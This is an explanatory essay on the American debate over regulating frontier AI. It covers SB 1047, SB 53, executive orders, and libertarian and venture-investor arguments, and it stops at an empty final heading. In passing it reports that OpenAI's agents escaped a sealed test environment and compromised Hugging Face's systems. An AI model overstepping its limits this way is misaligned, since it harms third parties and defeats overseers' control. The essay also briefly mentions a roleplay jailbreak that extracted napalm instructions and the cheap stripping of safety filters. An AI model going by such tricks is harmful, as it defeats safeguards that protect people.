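# The American debate over regulating frontier AI: libertarians, investors, nationalists and advocates of safety rules

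## How the argument over frontier AI divided into two camps

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, orders and agreements by which governments try to control how companies build, release and sell such models. Few companies build them, and the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Americans began to argue seriously about regulating these models in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the end of 2024 commentators usually sorted the participants into two camps, one for regulation and one against it.

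Since 2025, the division into two camps has described the debate less well. An administration that promised to leave AI alone has restricted who may use particular models, nationalists have disagreed about selling chips to China, and libertarians and advocates of safety rules have objected to the same uses of state power. "For or against regulation" may no longer describe the disagreement, partly because "regulation" covers measures that work in quite different ways.

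### Why govern the making of a model

American law already forbids much of the harm that people fear from AI. Hacking is a crime whether or not a chatbot helped, and so is releasing a pathogen. People such as the policy researcher Markus Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek argue for also regulating the company that built the model. In a July 2023 white paper, they and their co-authors introduced the term "frontier" model for general-purpose models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety.

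*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) gave several reasons why a rule on use alone may come too late. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers had had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered that telling it to think step by step improved its answers. Safeguards also fail, as they did in April 2023, when a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Capabilities spread too, and an open model about as able as GPT-3 appeared roughly two years after it. Researchers also found that they could strip the safety filters from one of Meta's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for less than $200.

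The point about spread is probably the strongest. A company can patch a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that strangers have copied. At that stage, a law that starts from the user's crime leaves only the user to punish. Anderljung and Korinek conceded that heavier duties on the most advanced developers could concentrate the market further, so they wanted subsidies for smaller players and antitrust enforcement alongside the rules.

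### The instruments

Under licensing, the strictest option, a company may not build, release or export a model until the government approves it, much as the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aircraft before it flies. For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek suggested that the developer bear the burden of proof by making a "safety case", an argument to a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

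Transparency laws are less demanding. They require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, but let them decide whether to release a model. The standard example is California's SB 53, which became law in 2025. While the bill was pending, analysts for the California State Assembly contrasted it with an earlier bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required a developer to maintain the ability to shut a model down in an emergency, while SB 53, as amended at that point, would have required the developer only to disclose whether it could.

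In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company does what it has promised. SB 1047 would have required one every year. Liability lets the state or an injured person recover money from a careless developer after harm has occurred. The bill would also have let California's attorney general sue for damages.

Use-based regulation sets rules for how people use a model, not for the model itself. For instance, a law might require anyone who uses an algorithm in an election to disclose its data and performance. Export controls limit what may go abroad or to foreign nationals. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

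In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that use-based rules can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, although many opponents of model regulation consider use-based rules the lighter option. They reasoned that every hospital or bank that wants to adopt AI bears compliance costs, and that lower adoption then hurts developers too. They preferred entity-based rules, which apply to a company once it spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing, whatever the properties of any one model.

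### 2023: licensing has friends in both parties

The early positions look odd in hindsight. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. Hendrix's (2023) transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*, shows Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, pushing hardest in the same direction. Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant and that AI needed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and Altman agreed.

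Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, dissented. She asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules on specific uses rather than on the technology itself, with the strictest rules where the risk to people was greatest. She did not think a new agency was necessary, though under Graham's questioning she conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a licence.

That September Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the idea into a legislative outline. Its first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023), but Congress enacted none of the outline.

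President Joe Biden acted without Congress. Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of what it called dual-use foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with possible military or criminal applications. For legal authority Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2, in the text in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report:

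- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and that anyone needs to run the model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model.

Until Commerce chose a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

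The order did not require companies to ask permission for anything. Anderljung and Korinek welcomed it but immediately saw a gap. If the Commerce Department learned that a developer was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what, if anything, the government could do.

### 2024: California's SB 1047

The camps took shape over a state bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. It used Biden's figure of 10^26 operations and added a second condition, that the computing cost more than $100 million. The bill was aimed at "critical harm", which in the final text, held in the document archive AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), includes mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covers mass casualties or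 at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acts with little human supervision in ways that would be criminal in a person, as well as other harms of similar gravity.

Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance each year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and could not have punished employees who took concerns to the state. If a violation did damage or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent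 of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million in training computation costs, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, not including damages.

Wiener had already made concessions. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) lists the amendments, which removed criminal penalties and a proposed Frontier Model Division, and required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" of safety. Several changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which then offered cautious support. Musk also supported the bill.

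Some of the field's senior scientists also supported California's AI bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum". They pointed out that it had no licensing regime and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. They thought catastrophic risks might emerge within years, and that the law would not be a hardship because it applied only to developers able to spend $100 million on one model. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that employees of the leading companies had signed a statement of support, some of them against their employers' position.

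OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter against it with the startup incubator Y Combinator. The letter warned that vague language could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). OpenAI's stance was less of a reversal than it looks, because Altman, its chief executive, had asked for federal licensing fifteen months earlier and the company now objected that a single state was the wrong regulator. But the bill was much milder than the licensing he had endorsed.

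Opponents of SB 1047 objected mainly that it targeted the wrong activity. Eight organisations, among them the trade association NetChoice and the free-market think tanks R Street Institute and TechFreedom, wrote in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". They argued that a developer cannot control what every customer does, and that the state can punish the customer who does harm. They added that the feared harms were "entirely theoretical", since no one was known to have used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but it was a weaker objection than they supposed, because the bill's supporters were talking about models that did not yet exist. The letter also relied on research which found that language models cannot acquire new skills independently. Even if that is right, SB 1047 dealt with the skills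 developers would train into future models, which the finding does not address.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought small developers would suffer most, Fortune (2024) reported, although the bill did not apply to them directly. The dispute was about models that one company builds and others adapt. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model was exempt, and responsibility stayed with the original developer. This protected startups, but it also gave a company like Meta, which let anyone download its models, a reason to stop releasing them. Startups would then have lost the models they adapted.

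Some opponents went further and called the bill a plot by big AI companies to burden their rivals, an instance of regulatory capture. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, replies that three of the biggest companies had fought the bill. This is good evidence against a plot, but weaker evidence that the law would not have favoured large firms in practice, since a company can dislike a rule that hurts its competitors even more.

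The bill passed, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and the law would then give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. But he rejected the claim that there was no problem, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought the state might well have to act alone if Congress did not act.

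Newsom had a point about size. The month he wrote, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation when it is run, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan judged that o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, though it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Newsom's other complaint is harder to defend. A rule that applied only once a model was put to a high-risk use would not have covered o1-mini on the day of its release either, and the bill's main duties concerned mass casualties and comparable disasters, not the "most basic functions" he said it would burden.

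### January 2025: Trump revokes the Biden order

Before Donald Trump returned to office, party had been a poor guide to anyone's position. Republican senators had asked for licences, and a Democratic governor had sided with Pelosi, OpenAI and the free-market think tanks. Trump's return made the dispute look partisan. He rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. This removed the reporting requirement that the order had imposed. Three days later Trump signed another order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which directs his advisers on technology, AI and national security to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

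### Turning points, 2025 to 2026

- **20 January 2025:** Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI.
- **3 June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers.
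- **8 December 2025:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 AI chips to approved customers in China.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- **March 2026:** The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump asks developers to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).
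- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have a draft bill to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- **14 September 2026:** Senate negotiators want a federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
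- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win control of Congress, and well-funded pro-AI campaign groups struggle to turn spending into victories, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

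## The libertarian case against regulating model development

Opponents of SB 1047 told Newsom that it regulated "model development instead of misuse". They were drawing on an argument that free-market writers had been making about technology for years. The best known of these writers is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who previously worked at the Cato Institute and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, often writes with him. They and their allies at Cato and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) accept that AI can do harm, but they think the government should punish people who do harm with a model and mostly leave its builders alone.

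### Permissionless innovation

Thierer wants the default to be "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may build and try new things without asking first, and the state steps in once there is identifiable harm. In the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he contrasts this with a "mother, may I" approach, where inventors need approval in advance. As R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the default, experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat.

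Thierer's favourite evidence is the internet. In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) attributed American dominance in computing to bipartisan decisions of the 1990s that let digital technology be "born free". This example gives his case some support, but the United States also became a leader in new drugs and aircraft, which it licenses.

A stronger libertarian argument is that regulation would delay the benefits of new models. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering holding back advanced models until developers had proved them safe, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with drugs. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) responded with the history of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became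 available in Europe. The FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Chilson and Thierer cite estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Delaying an AI model could do more harm, they argue, because it would hold up medical diagnosis, drug discovery and software security all at once.

But FDA caution also kept thalidomide largely off the American market while the drug was causing severe birth defects elsewhere. Chilson and Thierer also compare the ten to fifteen years a drug takes with the ten to fifteen months a model stays current. The figure for drugs runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work and trials as well as the agency's review. It is a poor guide to the burden of a test lasting a few weeks.

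### What a regulator cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central body can gather the scattered knowledge that millions of people act on every day. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* applied this argument to AI in December 2025. Users send billions of queries, complain about bad answers and switch to competitors, and companies correct their products in response. It argued that a federal board would see only a small part of this, and that its rules would still be based on the fears of the moment long after experience had disproved them.

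In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) draws on the economists' distinction between risk and uncertainty. Lyons argues that testers can estimate a drug's dangers because its chemistry is fixed, but nobody can assign probabilities to a language model's behaviour, which depends on billions of parameters and a nearly infinite range of inputs. Lyons asks how an official could certify a model as safe if developers cannot stop their own models from making things up.

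Anderljung and Korinek started from the same premise, that nobody can predict what a model will do, and concluded that someone should test it before release. Lyons is probably right that no test can show a model to be safe in general. But a test can look for particular abilities, as his own main example shows. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public for the time being, because internal testing had shown that it could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. Lyons concludes that no mandate was necessary, since the company acted by itself. That may be a good argument about who should do the testing, but the example weakens the claim that testers cannot know enough. Hayek's feedback also comes only after a mistake, so it cannot protect people from a mistake that kills them.

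### Officials and incumbents

Public choice is the branch of economics that assumes officials, like everyone else, pursue their own interests. An official who approves a dangerous product is blamed when it hurts someone, but one who delays a useful product rarely hears about it. Chilson and Thierer call the people who die waiting an "invisible graveyard". They therefore expect a regulator to err towards refusal even if all its staff are competent and honest.

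Large companies may also benefit from licensing, because they can afford lawyers and a delayed launch more easily than startups can, so a licence may keep competitors out. Lyons remarks that economists were less surprised than most when Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. Writing for Cato in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) adds that an agency with the power to hold back products can punish companies the government dislikes, and that the danger is greater when the product generates speech.

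This is a serious argument against a licensing board with wide discretion, but a weaker one against a duty to publish a safety plan, because an official who cannot withhold approval has much less to trade. Thierer himself told Congress that new federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules might be appropriate. If officials are self-interested, developers are too. A company racing its competitors collects the revenue from an early release, while strangers may bear much of the harm.

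### One fraud under two kinds of law

Suppose a swindler uses an AI model to imitate a young man's voice, calls his grandmother and persuades her to wire $9,000 for bail. Wire fraud is a federal crime whatever tool the caller used. A prosecutor has to find the swindler and prove the deception, but does not have to explain how the model works. State consumer protection law applies too, as Thierer noted, quoting the Massachusetts attorney general's office. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, argued that even the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have left such general laws in force. The grandmother can sue the swindler, and might try suing the developer for negligence if it ignored warnings that criminals were using its product. The model stays available to everyone else, including people who have lost their voices to illness.

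Under a licensing rule, the government would have acted before the telephone call. The developer would have had to show a regulator that its safeguards were good enough. These might have included checking that the owner of a voice had agreed to its use. The regulator would have had to decide how much fraud to tolerate for the sake of lawful uses, and lawful users would have had to wait for the decision. Good safeguards might have stopped many swindlers at once, including some the police would never catch, but a determined swindler could have turned to an open-weight model already in circulation.

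Existing law handles fraud fairly well. The loss is large for the victim, but a court can measure it and order repayment. Fraud is also common enough for people to learn from it. Lyons expects lawsuits to show, case by case, which designs and uses cause injury, and industry standards to develop from the results. Enforcement is the weak point, because a judgment is worth nothing if the swindler is abroad or has spent the money.

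### When nobody is left to pay

That weak point becomes the main objection when the harm is very large, because liability deters a company only up to what it can lose. If an accident has probability p and would cause harm H, the public faces an expected loss of p × H, but a company with assets A expects to pay at most p × A, however large H is.

A developer worth $10 billion might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage with its next model. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, because it can lose no more than it is worth. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $500 million but save the developer only $5 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would not buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Criminal law has a similar gap, because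 prison does not deter an attacker who expects to die. Courts also cannot compensate people who have been killed.

Libertarians have several answers. CEI wants more private insurance and an end to government contracts that shield companies from the cost of their mistakes. An insurer would have reason to inspect a developer before a disaster, but insurers also have limited assets, and a developer that did not want a policy would buy one only if the law required it. Lyons relies on reputation, which may well have influenced Anthropic's decision about Mythos. But reputation is little protection against a company that honestly misjudges its model, or one close to bankruptcy with little left to lose.

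The libertarians' best answer is that a bare possibility of catastrophe could justify banning almost anything, and that bans also harm people. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock discuss Thierer's approach as one option among several. They see the appeal of precaution when harms may be irreversible, but warn that strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight. The objection that harms may be irreversible therefore defeats the claim that liability is enough, but it doesn't show that licensing would work.

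The usefulness of Thierer's exception depends on what counts as a "concrete" threat. If only an actual disaster counts, the exception comes too late. If a test result counts, somebody has to run the test and have the power to act on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew that conclusion in June 2026, when he wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

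### Speech and the right to compute

Libertarians also have a constitutional argument. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get the government's permission before they speak. Chilson and Thierer think that requiring approval for "speech-generating tools" sounds very much like prior restraint. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-approval for AI models would slow innovation without improving safety* (2026) compares pre-approval to the requirement that former national security officials submit their books for review, a narrow process that has still led to years of disputes over delay and censorship.

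The argument is persuasive for a model that writes essays and less so for one that breaks into a hospital's computers, but the same model may do both. A rule based only on hacking ability would be easier to defend than one that let officials judge a model's opinions, though it would still delay people's use of the model for writing essays.

Some states have considered a broader protection. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets state and local governments restrict the lawful private use of computing only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way of achieving it. The essay *The Right to Compute* explains that courts normally uphold an economic regulation if they can think of any rational basis for it. Montana's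 test therefore shifts the burden of proof to the state.

The act names deception and fraud among the compelling interests, so it does not protect people who commit fraud. It also requires anyone who lets a critical AI system control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, though only after deploying the system. A state would find it harder to justify its own version of SB 1047. Preventing mass casualties is surely a compelling interest, but the state would have to demonstrate, before any had occurred, that its rule was necessary.

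Montana's act does not bind the federal government, and a later state legislature could amend or repeal it. A constitutional amendment would last longer, but New Hampshire's House killed a proposed one in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026). An ordinary right-to-compute bill also failed there, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026). Critics in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* suspect that such laws would mainly benefit large corporations by making their AI projects harder for state and local governments to regulate. Montana's law still lets the state act against nuisances from data centres.

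### Howard's argument from power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, reached a similar conclusion because he feared concentrated power. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) was a reply to Anderljung and Korinek's white paper. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as a pen manufacturer cannot guarantee it of a pen. He concluded that the only way to make a powerful model "safe" is to keep it from the public and offer a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But people inside the company would still have the full model, he warned, and could use it to build the next one faster than any outsider.

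Howard thought licensing would do little damage if AI progress stalled. But if AI became the most powerful technology in history, he thought licensing would hand it to a few companies and whoever stole it, and a licensing board would decide who else could have it. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk applications, require disclosure and secure sensitive equipment such as DNA printers, and he thought open models would let the public defend itself. His position is less libertarian than it sounds, since he praised parts of the European Union's AI Act.

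His worry about insiders has held up well. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a related point in remarks that Encode reproduces. She said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and that barriers to release would leave outsiders without access for longer.

Howard's claim that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity" has held up badly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed-off test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). If testing the agents counts as "using" them, then a rule on use would also cover much of development. Howard's faith in open access also depends on defenders being able to keep up with attackers. Software companies can often patch a flaw in days, but protecting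 a population from a new pathogen takes far longer.

### Preemption and national security

Libertarians disagree about whether anyone should stop the states from regulating AI, and if so, who. Thierer wants Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models, since California and New York would otherwise set policy for the whole country. Chilson says in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025) that states make good laboratories only while their experiments stay contained: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". The Cato Institute likewise treats model development as an interstate matter.

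Jason Pye, who founded the libertarian group Exiled Policy, opposed the moratorium on state AI regulation in RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025). He objected to taking away states' power to regulate when Congress had nothing to replace their rules with, and to using federal broadband money to make states comply. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) reported that Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky also opposed the moratorium.

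CEI accepts preemption, but CEI's *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* warns that Washington would replace fifty regulators with one and then expand its powers. It proposes a law that would also bar the federal government from most AI regulation. Thierer would instead put the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, and its parent agency in charge of frontier safety, with more authority if necessary. This is hard to reconcile with his distrust of agencies, although by his standards a single weak federal body may still be better than several strong state ones.

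Libertarians also disagree about national security. The Daily Economy would allow regulation where someone uses AI as a weapon of war or modifies it for crime. Mythos fits neither description, since it could exploit security flaws without being modified. When Trump introduced voluntary testing by executive order in June 2026, Thierer called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* was more favourable.

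Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone. Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, condemned the secrecy of the decision and asked Congress for a frontier safety law with clear standards and civilians in charge. Londoño also wants Congress to act, and would limit the rules to significant risks and subject regulators to oversight. Both proposals go well beyond punishing misuse, because some agency would have to decide which models meet the standard. That agency would face the same pressures from companies and politicians that libertarians expect to corrupt a licensing board.

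## What venture investors want from government

Some of the best-known opponents of AI regulation are investors who own shares in AI companies. A venture capital firm collects money from pension funds, universities and wealthy people and buys shares in young companies. Most of these companies fail or disappoint, so the firm depends on a few large successes. It profits when a bigger company buys one of them or when one lists on a stock exchange. The venture firm most active in this debate is Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. It is also the largest in America by assets under management, according to The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026).

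Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, share the libertarians' dislike of licensing and think the law should punish misuse. But they also want the federal government to spend money on AI, buy from startups and promote American technology abroad. They have a good deal to gain from this, since the firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI, the French developer Mistral and military suppliers such as Anduril, and Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. These interests are a reason to check the firm's arguments carefully, though the arguments may still be sound.

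### Andreessen's case for speed

Three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, Andreessen (2023) took the opposite side in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He started from research linking intelligence to better health, higher income and wiser decisions. If AI adds to human intelligence, he reasoned, it should improve nearly everything people use intelligence for. He imagined a patient tutor for every child and a research assistant for every scientist, and he expected fewer deaths in war because commanders would make fewer mistakes. He concluded that developing AI was "a moral obligation".

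The research he relied on compares individuals and shows that smarter people tend to do better. It doesn't show that the world improves when everyone, including swindlers and hostile armies, becomes more capable at once. He may still be right on balance, since intelligence has done far more good than harm so far.

Andreessen explained the demand for AI regulation with an old idea from economics. When America banned alcohol in the 1920s, sincere Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited from it. In the AI debate, he thought, the Baptists were people who honestly feared catastrophe, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he believed the big banks had won after 2008. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much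 larger. But several of them grew by absorbing failing rivals during the crisis, before the act existed, which weakens the example. The theory also applies to Andreessen, since an investor who profits from the absence of rules has as much reason to exaggerate as a chief executive who would benefit from them.

Andreessen dismissed the fear that AI might kill everyone by arguing that AI is not alive and so cannot want anything, any more than a toaster can. That argument looks weaker now, because software can pursue an objective in ways its makers did not intend without being alive. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). That incident is a long way from human extinction, though, and Andreessen's other complaint was fairer. He asked what observation would prove the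 pessimists wrong, and how anyone would know that a danger was getting close. Tests for particular abilities, such as hacking, are a partial answer.

Marc Andreessen wanted companies to be free to build AI as fast as they could, but without government protection from competition (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*). His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, declared that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths a form of murder (Fortune, 2023). The manifesto makes the libertarians' "invisible graveyard" argument in stronger language, and it also leaves out the people whom a premature release could kill.

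The manifesto also named "tech ethics" and "risk management" among its enemies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out that a16z had a written code of ethics and that Meta employed many people to work on "trust and safety". Andreessen could reply that a company may choose its own precautions without wanting the state to impose them.

### Little Tech

In July 2024 the two founders turned this outlook into a political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They considered bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, which they called "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the large incumbents. Incumbents, they argued, use regulatory capture to keep new competitors out. They promised to support any politician who supported startups, regardless of party or other opinions.

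The agenda includes active government support as well as leaving companies alone. Andreessen and Horowitz wanted new firms to rebuild the defence industry around AI and autonomous weapons, and they complained that military purchasing favoured established suppliers. They wanted more skilled immigration, more nuclear power and policies to bring manufacturing back to America. They also asked for a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed abroad against China and the European Union.

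Critics think the name "Little Tech" hides whose interests the agenda serves. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, found the name hollow coming from a director of Meta. The agenda also opposed a tax on unrealised capital gains and objected that regulators were stopping big companies from buying startups. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda Is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that both demands mainly benefit venture capitalists. The complaint about acquisitions also conflicts with the stated aim of weakening incumbents, because when Google buys a startup, the founders and investors get paid and Google has one fewer potential competitor. A reasonable counterargument is that investors would put less money into startups if they could not sell them. Allowing acquisitions may therefore lead to more startups, but incumbents will still buy some of them.

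The firm also objects that state AI laws burden startups more than large companies. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* argues that if a new state law forces a startup to change its product, the startup has to take engineers away from building it, whereas a large platform can absorb the cost. This is plausible for laws that cover every developer, but it applies less to laws that exempt small ones, as most proposals on frontier models do.

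### What the firm asks of Congress

The fullest statement of the firm's position is a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which appeared in late 2025. It would have Congress:

- forbid defendants to use AI as an excuse under criminal, civil rights, consumer protection or antitrust law, forbid children under 13 to use AI services without a parent's consent, and keep the regulation of model development in federal hands;
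- require companies to offer parental controls when they know that a user is a minor, to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, and to have procedures for users who mention suicide;
- permit states to police harmful uses and hear injury claims, and permit AI companies to share information about criminal misuse where antitrust law might now stop them;
- fund a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would offer startups and researchers computing power and data, as well as basic research, worker training, AI lessons in schools and more staff for the agencies that prosecute AI-related crime.

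Under the roadmap, a federal technical office might also test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control. This concedes more than Andreessen did in 2023, when he dismissed the danger of AI evading human control as superstition. But the roadmap does not give the office any power to act on a bad result.

The firm also accepts a national transparency standard, but a limited one. Developers of the more powerful base models would publish who built the model, when they released it and what period its training data covers. They would also list its intended uses, languages, types of input and output, and terms of service. The firm compares this to a nutrition label. The label would help customers choose between products, but it would not show whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities or what the tests had found. If Congress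 replaced the safety plans that SB 53 makes developers publish with this label alone, the public would know less about the most capable models than it does now.

The roadmap is weakest on cyberattacks. It accepts that AI could let people with few skills attack critical infrastructure, but concludes that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" because it also strengthens defenders. That would follow only if attackers and defenders gained equally and at the same speed. A hospital running ten-year-old software may take months to patch a flaw that an attacker's agent can exploit in an afternoon. The roadmap's recommendation that rules should not hinder defensive uses of AI is still sensible.

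A second set of requests concerns open models. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) said that 80 percent of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones. They also cited a study that found Chinese open models had reached 30 percent of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. The study was by a16z and OpenRouter, a marketplace for models in which a16z had invested. Ramaswamy and Perault want research grants, public computing power and government purchasing to support American open models, and a promise from governments not to ban such models, even indirectly. For example, a law that made developers revoke a user's licence would amount to a ban, because an open licence is irrevocable.

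Ramaswamy and Perault want agencies to consider open and proprietary tools on equal terms when purchasing. This request does not fit easily with their hope that a signalled preference for open tools will lead more developers to build them.

### A larger state than the libertarians want

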